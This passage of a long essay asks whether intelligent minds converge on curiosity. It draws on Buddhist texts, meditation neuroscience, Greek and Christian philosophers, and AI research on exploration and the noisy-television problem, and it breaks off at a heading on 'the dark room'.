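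Like the mind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the ideal practitioner in these discourses investigates only as a means to an end. This ideal fits the instrumental form of the convergence claim, and it conflicts with the universal form only if real people have achieved it. Malunkyaputta may have done so. He had wanted answers badly enough to give up his training for them, but in a later discourse he returns as an old man, asks the Buddha for brief instructions and becomes an arahant.

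But the evidence for this is religious literature, which followers passed down by word of mouth before anyone wrote it down. Buddhist scholars also kept asking questions that the arrow simile seems to discourage. Theravada monks divided the mind into dozens of components and argued about how many moments an act of perception takes.

### Bodhisattvas and omniscience

In Mahayana Buddhism, the main form in East Asia and Tibet, the ideal is instead the bodhisattva, who vows to become a buddha for the sake of all living beings, however long it takes. In a famous prayer, the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva asks to remain for as long as space and the world last, to relieve suffering. East Asian Buddhists often recite four vows, one of which is to master all the countless Buddhist teachings.

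Some Mahayana authors treat stillness as a temptation. In the *Daśabhūmika Sūtra*, a scripture about ten stages of a bodhisattva's career, a bodhisattva at the eighth stage reaches such deep peace that all effort stops. The buddhas then remind the bodhisattva of the original vow and point out how much of a buddha's knowledge the bodhisattva still lacks. Without their intervention, the bodhisattva would have passed into final nirvana at once.

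Mahayana scriptures also use the raft simile differently. The introduction to *The Water-Snake Simile* notes that in the *Diamond Sūtra* a person has to let go of the raft to cross, whereas in the older discourse the traveller holds on until he reaches the far shore.

In Mahayana thought, a buddha is omniscient. *The Ornament of the Mahayana Sutras*, an Indian treatise, holds that even the most advanced practitioner cannot become omniscient without studying five sciences: logic, grammar, medicine, the crafts and Buddhism itself. The treatise justifies most of this study as a way to help others or win over opponents, although the requirement looks much friendlier to curiosity than the arrow simile does. The seventh-century philosopher Dharmakīrti doubted that omniscience had to cover everything. He wanted a teacher who knew what people should pursue and avoid, and asked what use it was to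 anyone if the teacher also knew how many insects there were in the world. His successor Śāntarakṣita defended omniscience in the full sense.

The bodhisattva therefore explores far more than the arahant, but mostly for instrumental reasons. Nearly any fact might become useful to someone with countless beings to help, each with different problems, and no time limit. In the lever calculation, this corresponds to having an enormous number of pulls left, which makes exploring more worthwhile. Mahayana Buddhism doesn't show that awakened people love discovery for its own sake, but it does show that a tradition can aim to end craving and still value almost unlimited learning. The arahant's disinterest in cosmology therefore does not follow from Buddhism as such.

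### Meditators in the laboratory

Researchers have recently begun to record brain activity in people who say they can enter cessation. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a brief gap in experience, lasting milliseconds or seconds, from an extended state that meditators enter deliberately for a chosen period. Many meditators report clarity and openness after either kind, but Laukkonen and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested these effects.

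The most detailed study of brief cessations is *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis* (Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues, 2023), which used scalp electrodes to record one experienced meditator. According to Medical Xpress (2023), he had 37 cessations in 29 sessions. His alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles a second that is common in relaxed wakefulness, began to weaken about 40 seconds before each cessation and were weakest immediately afterwards. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined how activity in different brain regions was coordinated, again in one meditator. Laukkonen and colleagues describe preliminary results in which coordination in the alpha rhythm declined over the last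 20 seconds before a cessation and recovered within about 40 seconds.

These papers seem to be about the same man. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events* (2026) also analyses 29 recordings from a single person, and identifies him as a meditation teacher with about 23,110 hours of practice and a co-author of the paper. The researchers used his ratings of his own experiences to decide which events to analyse. The recordings show that something in his brain changed around the moments he picked out, but they cannot show that his experience stopped or that the same thing would happen in anyone else.

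The evidence on extended cessation is even thinner. Laukkonen and colleagues recorded one meditator and found that his alpha waves were less synchronised during cessation than when he was resting awake or napping. Ketamine and the anaesthetic propofol have a similar effect. Practitioners often say that the body cools and the heart slows, but the researchers did not observe this during 90 minutes of cessation. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from their data.

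*Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first brain-scanning study of the extended state. The participants were three men aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated they had meditated for at least 9,000 to 35,000 hours. Each tried to stay in cessation for three periods of about 15 minutes, pressing a button as he began to enter and again when he came out. For comparison, they silently recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives.

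Yang and colleagues measured how closely activity in each small patch of the brain was synchronised with activity in its immediate neighbours. During cessation, this local synchrony was higher in visual areas and lower in areas involved in memory, bodily feeling and judging what things are worth. It was also lower in part of the ventral tegmental area, a major source of the dopamine that contributes to wanting. But local synchrony does not measure how active an area is. Also, in one of the three men, some changes in deeper and higher-level regions went in the opposite direction.

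The participants' accounts match the scriptures closely in several respects. Two of them said that mental activity returned first, then bodily sensation and finally inner speech, the order Dhammadinnā gives. All three said that they usually felt inclined to solitude afterwards, and she says that the mind of someone emerging from cessation "inclines to seclusion". This could mean that the participants had reached the state she describes, or that people who spend thousands of hours on a Buddhist practice learn what to expect. The second match may also be a coincidence of wording, because according to a commentary that Nanamoli and Bodhi cite, "seclusion" here means nibbana rather than solitude.

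Researchers also have trouble establishing that modern meditators and Buddhaghosa mean the same thing by cessation. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* notes that practitioners and lineages interpret cessation in significantly different ways. *Some comments on Cessations of consciousness in meditation*, a reply to Laukkonen and colleagues, criticizes them for merging the jhanas of the early discourses with those of Buddhaghosa's manual, but calls this a minor flaw.

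None of these studies measured curiosity. However, the man in the brief-cessation studies helped write papers about his own brain, which is a small piece of evidence that he is still curious.

### Meditators who lose their motivation

Ordinary meditators are easier to study than people who can enter cessation. In *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had had difficult or distressing experiences. Some said their goals had changed, and some had lost motivation or the ability to enjoy things. For some, such difficulties lasted years.

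A changed goal and a loss of all motivation have very different implications for the convergence claim. Someone who leaves a law firm to spend more time on retreat has found a new project, perhaps an absorbing one. Someone who no longer enjoys anything resembles Habib's professor, and if they are distressed by this, they have not endorsed the change. Lindahl and colleagues show that meditation can weaken motivation in people who had not sought that effect. They selected people who had struggled, so their study cannot show how common either outcome is among meditators in general.

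Personality questionnaires suggest that meditators as a group are curious. Van den Hurk and colleagues (2011), in *On the Relationship Between the Practice of Mindfulness Meditation and Personality*, found that experienced meditators were more open to experience than people who did not meditate. The obvious explanation is that open people are more likely to try meditation, and a comparison made at one time cannot rule this out. Openness also covers much besides curiosity. Still, if years of practice usually ended interest in new things, experienced meditators would be more likely to score much lower on openness than to score higher.

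### Novelty in a single breath

Meditators who seem to have given up novelty may still be exploring, but on a smaller scale. A person who watches their breath for ten hours a day may notice that no two breaths are alike, and may find the differences as absorbing as other people find travel.

An early experiment seemed to support this. Kasamatsu and Hirai (1966), in *An Electroencephalographic Study on the Zen Meditation*, played a repeated click to people while recording their brain waves. A click normally interrupts the alpha rhythm, but the interruption gets shorter as the listener gets used to the sound, which is called habituation. In three Zen masters, the response hardly shrank, as though they heard every click afresh. Becker and Shapiro (1981) ran a similar experiment with larger groups in *Physiological Responses to Clicks During Zen, Yoga, and TM Meditation*. Meditators from all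 three traditions habituated about as quickly as people who did not meditate. The original result may have been a fluke, or it may apply only to a few exceptional people.

*Meditation and complexity*, a 2025 review, concludes that brain signals are more complex, or less predictable, during meditation than in normal wakefulness. It suggests a link with a "beginner" state of mind in which old biases weaken. However, a more complex signal does not necessarily mean that the person is discovering anything. The review found that psychedelic drugs have a similar effect, and a person on LSD may see many new patterns without learning anything from them.

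The fine-grained view is probably right about much of the training. Someone learning to observe their own mind has plenty to discover, and many meditators describe the early years as a kind of exploration. But Buddhaghosa's instructions lead to the same three findings every time. The monk leaves each level of concentration and sees that it was impermanent, painful and not-self. He repeats this lesson so that he will stop caring about the details that vary from one level to the next.

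If the accounts of cessation are right, nothing appears during it, so there is no finer detail to examine. The fine-grained view also does not settle what an arahant is like after the training has ended. It mainly rules out using meditators still working towards awakening as examples of incurious people.

### Relief from suffering

Another objection is that Buddhists seek cessation only because they suffer. A mind that did not suffer would have no reason to seek it and might keep exploring forever.

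The texts present cessation as a relief. In dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha recalls how he learned to concentrate before his awakening. When he reached the first jhana, the sensual thoughts that still occurred to him felt like an affliction, as pain does to someone who has been enjoying himself. At each higher level in the discourse, he tries to escape whatever disturbance remains, until perception and feeling stop.

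However, suffering in this sense includes much more than pain. Another discourse contains the saying "whatever is felt is included in suffering". The translator Piya Tan explains that this means feelings do not last and so cannot provide lasting happiness. He notes that even some of the Buddha's monks mistook it to mean that every feeling hurts. By this definition, a mind could suffer without ever being in pain if its satisfactions faded.

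Curious minds seem to suffer in this way almost by definition. The pleasure of solving a puzzle fades, and the next puzzle is mildly uncomfortable until it is solved. A mind that found nothing unsatisfactory, including its own ignorance, might have no reason to seek cessation, but it would also lack one motive people have for seeking answers. It could still explore because it enjoyed learning or had calculated that learning would be useful.

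If suffering had merely blocked people's curiosity, as the symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder may have blocked Mr. B's, then curiosity should return once the suffering has gone. The objection therefore also implies that arahants should take up subjects such as astronomy. In the scriptures, they mostly meditate, look after one another, answer questions and enjoy quiet places instead. Verses that the tradition attributes to Mahākassapa, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, describe his delight in rain-washed mountains and the cries of peacocks, but he does not ask why peacocks cry. This evidence is limited because the monks who composed and preserved the scriptures wanted to encourage renunciation and had little reason to record an arahant's hobbies.

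### Coming back to teach

Many practitioners who claim deep attainments lead busy lives, which is good evidence that such people stay capable. Tradition says the Buddha taught for 45 years, and Buddhaghosa's monk arranges in advance to leave cessation if his community needs him. Dhammadinnā answers a long series of difficult questions so well that the Buddha says he would have answered the same way.

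It is weaker evidence that they stay curious, because people can teach out of compassion or duty. A teacher has to find out what a pupil misunderstands, but only as a means of helping. In their conversation, Visākha asks all the questions and Dhammadinnā none. When he finally asks what the counterpart of nibbana is, she tells him that he has gone too far and failed to grasp "the limit to questions". (The form of the discourse may explain this, since its purpose is to present her answers.)

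According to the Canon, the Buddha almost did not teach. After his awakening, he thought that others would struggle to understand the teaching and that explaining it would be tiresome, so his mind inclined towards doing nothing. A god had to persuade him that some people would benefit. On this account, awakening left him able to act but with no strong urge to, and he taught out of concern for others. He is a more useful example here than a patient who needs prompting to eat, because he could plan and sustain decades of work once he had a reason. If the account is accurate, it suggests that a person could lose most craving and remain effective.

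### Approval that training has shaped

Monks and nuns who say they have ended craving generally approve of the result. But they have spent years in communities that praise it, under teachers who correct them when they disagree. In the discourse about the raft, the Buddha publicly rebukes a monk named Ariṭṭha for thinking that sensual pleasures are harmless, and Ariṭṭha sits silent with drooping shoulders. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a person who swallowed a pill that made them want titanium cubes would also approve of the result.

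Approval from people who complete Buddhist training counts for more than approval from people who take the pill, partly because the training works slowly enough for them to judge each stage before going on to the next. They can also leave. Theravada monks may give up their robes at any time, and many men in Thailand ordain for only a few weeks or months. Practitioners have also lived with more and less craving and can compare the two, although their standards have changed by the time they do.

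Dropout also biases the evidence. People who find that the training makes life flat or pointless tend to stop, so those who continue for thirty years are the ones it suited. Some of the meditators Lindahl and colleagues interviewed had lost motivation and were unhappy about it, and they had followed many of the same practices that others praise. A fairer survey would ask everyone who began, including those who quit, whether they were right to start and whether they miss anything they used to wonder about.

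Even so, a defender of the convergence claim cannot entirely dismiss approval that comes from training, because training also shapes curious people's approval of curiosity. Physicists learn to love open problems from teachers who love them, in departments that people bored by the work have already left. If that history does not invalidate a physicist's considered judgement that discovery is worth devoting a life to, a nun's considered judgement that she can do without discovery also deserves some weight.

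## Philosophers and monks who sought rest from inquiry

In the arrow simile, the Buddha judged questions by whether answering them would relieve suffering. Some Greek philosophers used a similar standard, and Christian monks and theologians warned that wanting to know can be a vice. Most of these people wrote a great deal and were plainly curious, so they are poor examples of incurious minds. They are more relevant to the related idea that an intelligent mind would come to love exploration for its own sake if it thought long enough about how to live.

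### Epicurus on when to stop

Epicurus (341–270 BC) held that only pleasure is good in itself and that the greatest pleasure is freedom from pain and anxiety. He thought much anxiety came from believing that the gods send thunderbolts and eclipses, or that death will be terrible. He wrote in *Principal Doctrines* 11 that people would not need to study nature if these fears never troubled them and they understood the limits of pain and desire. In Doctrine 12, he added that people who do have these fears cannot get rid of them without studying nature.

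O'Keefe (2013), in *Epicurus' Garden*, concludes that Epicurus valued understanding the world only as a means to an end. Gaining that understanding still took a lot of work. Epicurus and his followers developed a theory of atoms moving through empty space, and explained the apparent design of animals by arguing that badly adapted species had died out. Epicurus' main work, *On Nature*, filled 37 books, most of which are lost.

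But Epicurus was content to leave many questions open. In a letter to his follower Pythocles, which Diogenes Laertius copied into *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), Epicurus says that knowledge of the heavens has no purpose except peace of mind and firm conviction. He tells Pythocles to accept every explanation that fits what people observe rather than choose one. An eclipse may happen because the sun's light goes out or because something passes in front of it, and the moon may have its own light or reflect the sun's. As in the arrow simile, the answer would change nothing, because people have no reason to fear the gods if every possible explanation involves only matter in motion.

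Epicurus warned against longing to discover what nobody can know, but this policy led him to treat some answerable questions as unanswerable. Aristotle had already explained lunar eclipses by the earth's shadow, and had used the shadow's curved edge as evidence that the earth is round. Epicurus dismissed the "servile artifices of the astronomers" and wrote that the sun is roughly as large as it looks.

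Epicurus also thought that a little astronomy could make people more afraid. According to his *Letter to Herodotus, 45*, people who know about solstices and eclipses, but not what the heavenly bodies really are, are as frightened as everyone else, and perhaps more, because their knowledge makes them curious about things they cannot explain. The formula for the value of information leaves out the fear that a partial answer can cause.

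Nearly four centuries later, Plutarch, in *Non Posse Suaviter Vivi Secundum Epicurum* (roughly, "a pleasant life is impossible if you follow Epicurus"), replied that animals have never feared the gods, so Epicureans work hard for a peace that any animal already has. He also thought they were depriving themselves of one of the greatest pleasures, that of learning. He gave the example of the astronomer Eudoxus, who wished he could stand beside the sun and learn its shape and size, even if it burned him to death. Another example was Archimedes, whose servants had to drag him from his diagrams to be oiled at the baths, where he kept drawing lines on his belly with a scraper. Plutarch added that he had never heard of a glutton shouting "I have eaten" the way Archimedes shouted "Eureka".

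Epicurus accepted that learning is pleasant. One of his *Vatican Sayings*, in Peter Saint-Andre's 2010 translation, is that in philosophy enjoyment comes along with learning, not afterwards. Kenodoxia's *Why knowing things is good* (2012) takes this to mean that knowledge is pleasant in itself, whether or not it later brings safety or calm. But Epicurus also taught that once pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot increase. On that theory, a calm person who never learns anything new is as happy as Archimedes. Epicurus is therefore a fair counterexample to the universal claim if he described his own values correctly, though he wrote 37 books about nature and may have cared about the subject more than his theory allowed.

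### The sceptics who kept searching

Epicurus thought he had found enough answers to be calm, but the Pyrrhonian sceptics, named after the philosopher Pyrrho, claimed to have become calm without finding any. Sextus Empiricus, a doctor who probably lived in the second or third century AD, says in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that scepticism began with talented people who were troubled by contradictions. For example, Greeks thought tattoos shameful, while many Egyptians tattooed their babies. These people tried to work out who was right, hoping that the answer would bring them peace. The arguments on each side seemed equally strong, so they suspended judgement, and to their surprise they felt calm anyway. Sextus compares them to the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, where it left exactly the mark he wanted.

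Sceptics learned to balance the arguments on almost any question. If someone says that tattoos are shameful, a sceptic asks for a proof, and then for a proof of the proof. The answers go on forever, circle back, or end in an assumption, and an opponent can just as easily assume the reverse. If a theory still seems unanswerable, the sceptic points out that nobody knew of it before its inventor was born, and that a good argument against it may also be undiscovered.

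That last point is a reason to keep looking as well as to withhold belief, and Sextus says that sceptics "keep on searching". He uses this to distinguish them from people who think they have found the truth and people who think nobody can. But he also says that sceptics study nature to oppose every argument with an equally strong one, and to reach tranquillity. It is hard to see why people would keep looking for an answer if doing without one had made them calm.

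Scholars have tried to reconcile the two statements in several ways. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2011) describes Gisela Striker's reading, in which the sceptic stops searching for the truth after realising that calm comes from suspending judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) summarises other views. Casey Perin thinks that sceptics want both truth and tranquillity. Svavar Svavarsson distinguishes the goal of an activity from a person's reason for doing it. For example, a woman who plays chess only to keep her lonely uncle company still tries to checkmate him. On his view, sceptics use methods that aim at the truth, but do so to stay calm.

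Myles Burnyeat raised a different problem. He argued that people can relax about a question only if they are satisfied, at least for now, that no answer is coming, and sceptics are not supposed to believe that. This seems too strong, since plenty of people don't know whether there is life on other planets, think somebody may find out, and aren't troubled by the question. Sextus says only that calm follows suspension of judgement "as a shadow follows its substance". He is reporting what happened to the sceptics, and this doesn't require them to believe that the search is hopeless.

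So the two statements are compatible, at least if searching means examining arguments and staying open to new ones. They are less compatible if it means wanting badly to know. According to Sextus, the sceptics started inquiring because contradictions upset them, and suspending judgement removed the upset. Epistemic curiosity scales include the discomfort of an unsolved problem as part of curiosity, and the sceptics had trained themselves not to feel it. They do not count against the convergence claim if Perin is right that they still cared about the truth. If Svavarsson is right, however, they show that a person can keep inquiring with great skill for a reason other than love of discovery.

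### Augustine and Aquinas on the wrong kind of knowing

*The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books* gives a much harsher account of curiosity. Augustine describes it as a vain longing "cloaked under the name of knowledge and learning", and calls it the lust of the eyes because sight is the sense people use most to find things out. He distinguishes it from the desire for pleasure. People seeking pleasure look for what is beautiful, fragrant or soft, but curiosity also makes them run to look at a mangled corpse, even though it makes them shudder. Augustine had noticed the puzzle that Loewenstein later described, that people want information even when it does them no good.

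Augustine (354–430) wrote the *Confessions* as a bishop in North Africa, after giving up a career teaching rhetoric. He no longer cared about the theatre or the movements of the stars. But a dog chasing a hare across a field could still distract him from serious thought, and at home he would find himself watching a lizard catch flies. He says he went on to praise God for such creatures, but that this was not why he had started looking. Like Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he wanted to be rid of his desire. His case shows that a very able person can reject curiosity after long thought and still be curious.

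Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) used "curiosity" for a vice and "studiousness" for the good form of the same desire. Catholic Treasury Network's *Studiousness* summarises his view that this virtue belongs to temperance, because it moderates the appetite for knowledge as other virtues moderate appetites for food or sex. Aquinas thought studiousness also had to overcome laziness, since learning is tiring.

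Aquinas's discussion of curiosity as a vice, translated in New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, begins with the objection that nobody can want knowledge too much, because knowledge is essentially good. Aquinas agreed that knowing the truth is good in itself, but he thought people could pursue it wrongly in four ways, as The Conservative Reformer's *The Vanity of Understanding* explains. They may neglect a duty for a less useful study, like priests who read plays instead of the gospels. They may also consult demons, study created things without relating them to God, or attempt questions that are beyond them. According to the Catholic Treasury Network, he also counted idle sightseeing and watching other people in order to criticise them as forms of this vice.

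Both men spent their lives on hard questions, and they mostly redirected their curiosity towards God rather than rejecting knowledge. Aquinas agreed with part of the universal claim, since he valued knowledge for its own sake. But he would not have admired everything that modern defenders of curiosity admire. A zoologist who wants to know about beetles for no further purpose might be curious in his bad sense.

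### A fifty-hour day

Evagrius of Pontus (about 345–399), who lived among monks in the Egyptian desert, described a restlessness called acedia, which he blamed on a demon. In the translation on Early Church Texts, the demon attacks at about ten in the morning. The sun seems to stop, so the day feels fifty hours long. The monk keeps looking out of his window, then rushes out of his cell to check how far the sun has moved. Soon he dislikes the cell, his work and his companions, and imagines other places where life would be easier. *The Sin of Sloth or the Illness of the Demons?* (2005) notes that Evagrius ranked acedia as the most troublesome of eight kinds of demonic thought.

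These monks had chosen to live with almost no variety, and most of them presumably thought the choice was right. The wish for change still came back, as it does within minutes when psychologists leave volunteers alone with their thoughts. Evagrius told monks to stay in their cells during an attack of restlessness, however good their excuse for leaving, and promised them deep peace afterwards. To help them overcome it, he also advised them to watch their thoughts closely and patiently, noting when each kind came and went.

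Acedia is better evidence about novelty-seeking than about curiosity. The monk checks the sun to see how long he must wait for his meal, and he wants to be somewhere else more than he wants to find anything out. Acedia fits John David Pressman's expectation that monotony pushes a mind to do something different. It also suggests that people in quiet, repetitive lives have not necessarily lost their taste for novelty, since some may be resisting it every morning. Evagrius's promise of peace suggests that some monks overcame it, but he was writing to encourage them and did not count those who gave up and went home.

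### Whether a perfect mind would stop

Christian writers also disagreed about what a mind would want if it no longer had to fight distraction. Aquinas thought its desire to know would come to rest. His example, like one of Epicurus's, was an eclipse. Someone who sees an eclipse without knowing its cause wonders about it and inquires until he understands what the cause is. Aquinas believed that God is the first cause of everything, so he thought the intellect keeps wanting to know until it sees God's essence. He thought the blessed see it after death, and that their intellect then has nothing further to seek.

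Aquinas argued that this eternity would not be boring, because people never tire of something while they still wonder at it. The blessed see God but never understand him completely, so they never stop wondering. This complicates his position, because wonder was also what had made the person ask about the eclipse.

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, thought that the desire would never come to rest. Gregory of Nyssa, in *Moses and the Vision of God*, asks why Moses begged God to show himself when the two had already spoken like friends. God grants the prayer in one sense and refuses it in another, by telling Moses that what he wants is more than a human being can contain. In the reading on Insight Timer's *The Third Theophany*, Gregory concludes that Moses' desire is satisfied precisely because it stays unsatisfied. Extracts from Gregory's *Life of Moses* give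 the reasoning:

1. Only its opposite can limit a good thing, as death limits life.
2. God is goodness itself and contains nothing opposed to it, so God has no limit.
3. People who know what is good want to share in it, and a desire for something unlimited has no natural stopping place.
4. Anyone who stops making progress in virtue has therefore begun to move towards evil.

The restaurant calculation, in which the best possible restaurant was worth 1 a visit, helps to show where Aquinas and Gregory differ. A diner whose favourite is worth 0.99 should try another only if more than about 9,800 visits remain, and for a favourite worth 0.999 the threshold is nearly a million. A diner whose favourite is worth exactly 1 should never try another, even with eternity to spend. For Aquinas, the vision of God corresponds to the restaurant worth 1. Gregory denies that there is a maximum, and if quality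 has no upper limit and the visits never end, another trial is always worthwhile. (The comparison is loose, because Gregory imagines going further into one thing, not trying many.) The two therefore disagree mainly about how much there is to find and how much of it a finite mind can take in, and they could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about how intelligence affects desire.

In December 1273, after an experience while saying Mass, Thomas Aquinas stopped work on his unfinished *Summa Theologica*. He reportedly told his secretary that everything he had written seemed like straw compared with what he had seen. He wrote almost nothing more and died the following March. The story comes from second-hand testimony given decades later by people who wanted the Church to declare him a saint, and some biographers suspect a stroke or exhaustion. Three months of illness and travel is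 also too short a time to show that he had permanently lost interest in questions.

### Schopenhauer's quieted will

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) was an atheist who thought that understanding could end desire. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that everything people do expresses a blind striving, which he called the will. They suffer while they lack what they want, enjoy a short relief when they get it, and then become bored until they want something else. The intellect normally serves the will by noticing whatever might be useful or dangerous. But a few people come to see that the same will is at work in everyone, including their rivals. This insight can quieten the will so that they stop striving, as he believed Christian saints and Indian ascetics had done.

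If Schopenhauer was right, a mind that understood enough would give up exploring along with everything else it wanted. He did not think it would become unconscious or stupid. He compared the saint to a clear mirror, because the saint still perceives the world but pursues nothing in it. The Buddhist arahant may be similar.

However, the insight Schopenhauer had in mind has little to do with general intelligence. He thought that a saint might believe all sorts of absurd superstitions, and that most people who renounce the world do so because of great suffering rather than understanding. He may also have had the order of events wrong, since people could lose their desires first, for whatever reason, and find his theory convincing afterwards. Schopenhauer himself did not give up his desires. In old age he ate large dinners at a hotel in Frankfurt, played the flute, followed the sciences for evidence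 that supported his philosophy, and was delighted when he finally became famous.

### What the disagreement is worth

These thinkers were highly able and spent decades on the question of how to live, so if careful reflection reliably led to a love of exploration, they should have developed one. Gregory did come to value endless discovery, and Aristotle, who thought everyone naturally desires to know, ranked contemplation above every other activity. But Epicurus concluded that inquiry was a cure that healthy people do not need, and Schopenhauer thought the wisest people give up wanting altogether.

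A few famous people are too small a sample to show how often reflection has either result. The written record is also biased towards inquiry, because people who love thinking are more likely to become philosophers, and anyone who decided to stop asking questions would probably have stopped writing too.

A stronger objection is that the disagreement came from factual errors. Reflective endorsement requires informed thought, and these people lacked a great deal of information. Aquinas and Gregory cannot both be right about God, and Epicurus was wrong about the sun's size by a factor of billions. They might have agreed if they had known more, but some of the disagreement would probably survive. Plutarch could have persuaded Epicurus that the sun is enormous without persuading him that it matters. Eudoxus would have died to learn its size, while Epicurus would have asked whether knowing it made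 anyone less afraid. Neither attitude contains an obvious mistake in reasoning.

Each of these men may have found good arguments for values that upbringing or temperament had already given him. Augustine and Aquinas reasoned within a church, the later Epicureans reasoned within a school that revered its founder, and the sceptics began by being unusually upset by contradictions. If reflection did little to shape their values, their disagreement does not show that it leads able people in different directions. But this would not support the expectation that reflection makes minds curious either, because reflection that weak would leave an incurious mind much as it was.

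## Which features of the human cases could recur in artificial minds

Some causes of the human cases, such as strokes and heroin's effects on the brain, depend on human biology and couldn't occur in a machine. Other causes don't require a body. Any agent that compares only today's options, as Heyman thinks drug users do, can drift into a way of life that is worse by its own standards. Any agent that searches can also reach a point where further searching is unlikely to be worth the effort. Whether an artificial mind would resemble these people depends partly on what makes a learning agent curious.

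### When learning produces curiosity

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that curiosity has no special status among abilities. An agent that learns from reward will become curious if curiosity brings reward, and otherwise it won't. For curiosity to bring reward, Gwern says, the world has to contain novelty, but not so much that nothing the agent learns stays useful. The agent has to be able to benefit from learning, which plants cannot do and herbivores do only a little. It also needs a memory and a life long enough to make learning worth the effort.

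Curiosity is also less useful to an agent that can copy what others have learned. A kitten practises pouncing because it can't copy the skill from an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a fully trained mind and need only a few minutes to adjust to its new legs.

A fleet of robots might explore well even if none of them is curious. Suppose 1,000 robots share everything they learn, and one of several routes has a 5% chance of being the best. The fleet could send 50 robots down that route. Each robot, which Gwern compares to a closed-minded fanatic, would stick to the route until it succeeded or broke, and the fleet would then update its shared model.

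Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested some of these conditions. They trained a small language model to choose among three levers and gave it no bonus for novelty or information. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the best lever scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the payoffs stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, but only 0.04 when they changed every round. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (small units of data) to 32 also reduced its score to about zero.

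The results gave less support to the condition about a long life. When training gave no weight to reward from later rounds, the model still explored the levers, apparently because its choices varied more when it had little evidence. In a harder task, crossing a frozen lake full of holes, the same change cut its score from 0.67 to 0.41. In both tasks the model explored without being rewarded for exploration itself, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a mind can investigate things without being curious.

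### Whether only beginners need it

Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that a mind needs a curiosity drive to become capable. Rentschler and Roberts's result seems to count against this, since their model learned to explore without one. However, the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and it learned to explore from a stock of random moves that the researchers had generated beforehand. A mind may therefore need the results of exploration but be able to get them from others. Language models owe much of their ability to text by people who were curious, and Gwern suggests that even videos of people attempting idiotic stunts could spare an AI some experiments of its own. Such material is less help to a system meant to discover things no human knows, because it will run out of other people's discoveries.

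In an online discussion, a commenter argued that an AI that never got bored would be bad at open-ended work. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, replied that if he wanted to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible, and set safety aside, he would give it innate boredom during its "childhood". He would then let the boredom fade to zero as the AI learned more flexible strategies that served the same purpose.

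If that worked, the adult AI would have no drive to explore but would keep its other motives, unlike the patients who lost nearly all motivation after a brain injury. Older people are more curious than younger ones about trivia questions, so human curiosity does not simply fade with age.

The adult AI would also need a way to notice when the world had changed. Gruaz and colleagues point out that an agent that explores everywhere and then settles in one small region may have an accurate map, but will miss anything valuable that later appears elsewhere. In their simulations, seeking information was usually the best way to discover places and learn how they connect, while seeking novelty spread an agent's visits more evenly. Agents that sought both did close to the best on every measure. These results are a practical reason for developers to build in something like curiosity, at least for agents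 that start out knowing nothing about their surroundings.

A drive of that kind could still be much simpler than human curiosity. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that people are also fond of their own curiosity, and feel some kinship when they see a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. An agent could explore well without either feeling.

### Random pictures and slot machines

Rewarding an agent for curiosity can itself make the agent stop exploring. A simple method is to reward surprise, which researchers usually measure as

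surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. This works well in many video games. In a passage that Isegoria's *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* reprints, the writer Janelle Shane explains that such an agent learns to dodge monsters and pits because dying always leads to the same boring sequence.

But suppose the agent finds a television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures whenever it changes the channel. Even after the agent has learned all it can about the television, each picture has a probability of 1/1,024 and so brings 10 bits of surprise. A familiar corridor brings almost none, so the agent stays with the television. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this noisy-television problem by putting a television in a simulated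 maze and letting an agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly than it did without the television.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to reward learning progress. Poli and colleagues applied the same measure to students watching cartoon animals. In Csaky's version, from *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), the agent's reward is the surprise of recent observations under its old model minus their surprise under its updated model. For the television, both figures are 10 bits, so the reward is zero and the agent has no reason to stay. A corridor it already knows also gives no reward. The agent gets the most reward from things it doesn't yet understand but can learn. Learning progress can be hard to estimate in practice, and Amayuelas and colleagues mention a system, WorldLLM, that did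 better when its reward was prediction error.

Slot machines seem to hold people's attention the way a television showing random static holds the attention of a curiosity-driven artificial agent. Nobody can predict the next spin, even after watching ten thousand. In both cases, uncertainty that never shrinks keeps a learner watching.

The causes differ, though, because a slot machine sometimes pays money, while the television gives the agent only surprise. Dopamine's effects on some Parkinson's patients suggest that it also contributes to human gambling. Many heavy players may not be seeking surprise. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll reports that machine gamblers in Las Vegas often played to stay in a trance-like "zone" where nothing else mattered, and that some found a big win an interruption.

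The noisy television is therefore a poor model of gambling, but it matters for the convergence claim. It shows that an agent can have a strong drive that its designers call curiosity and still end up watching a screen from which it learns nothing.

### The dark room

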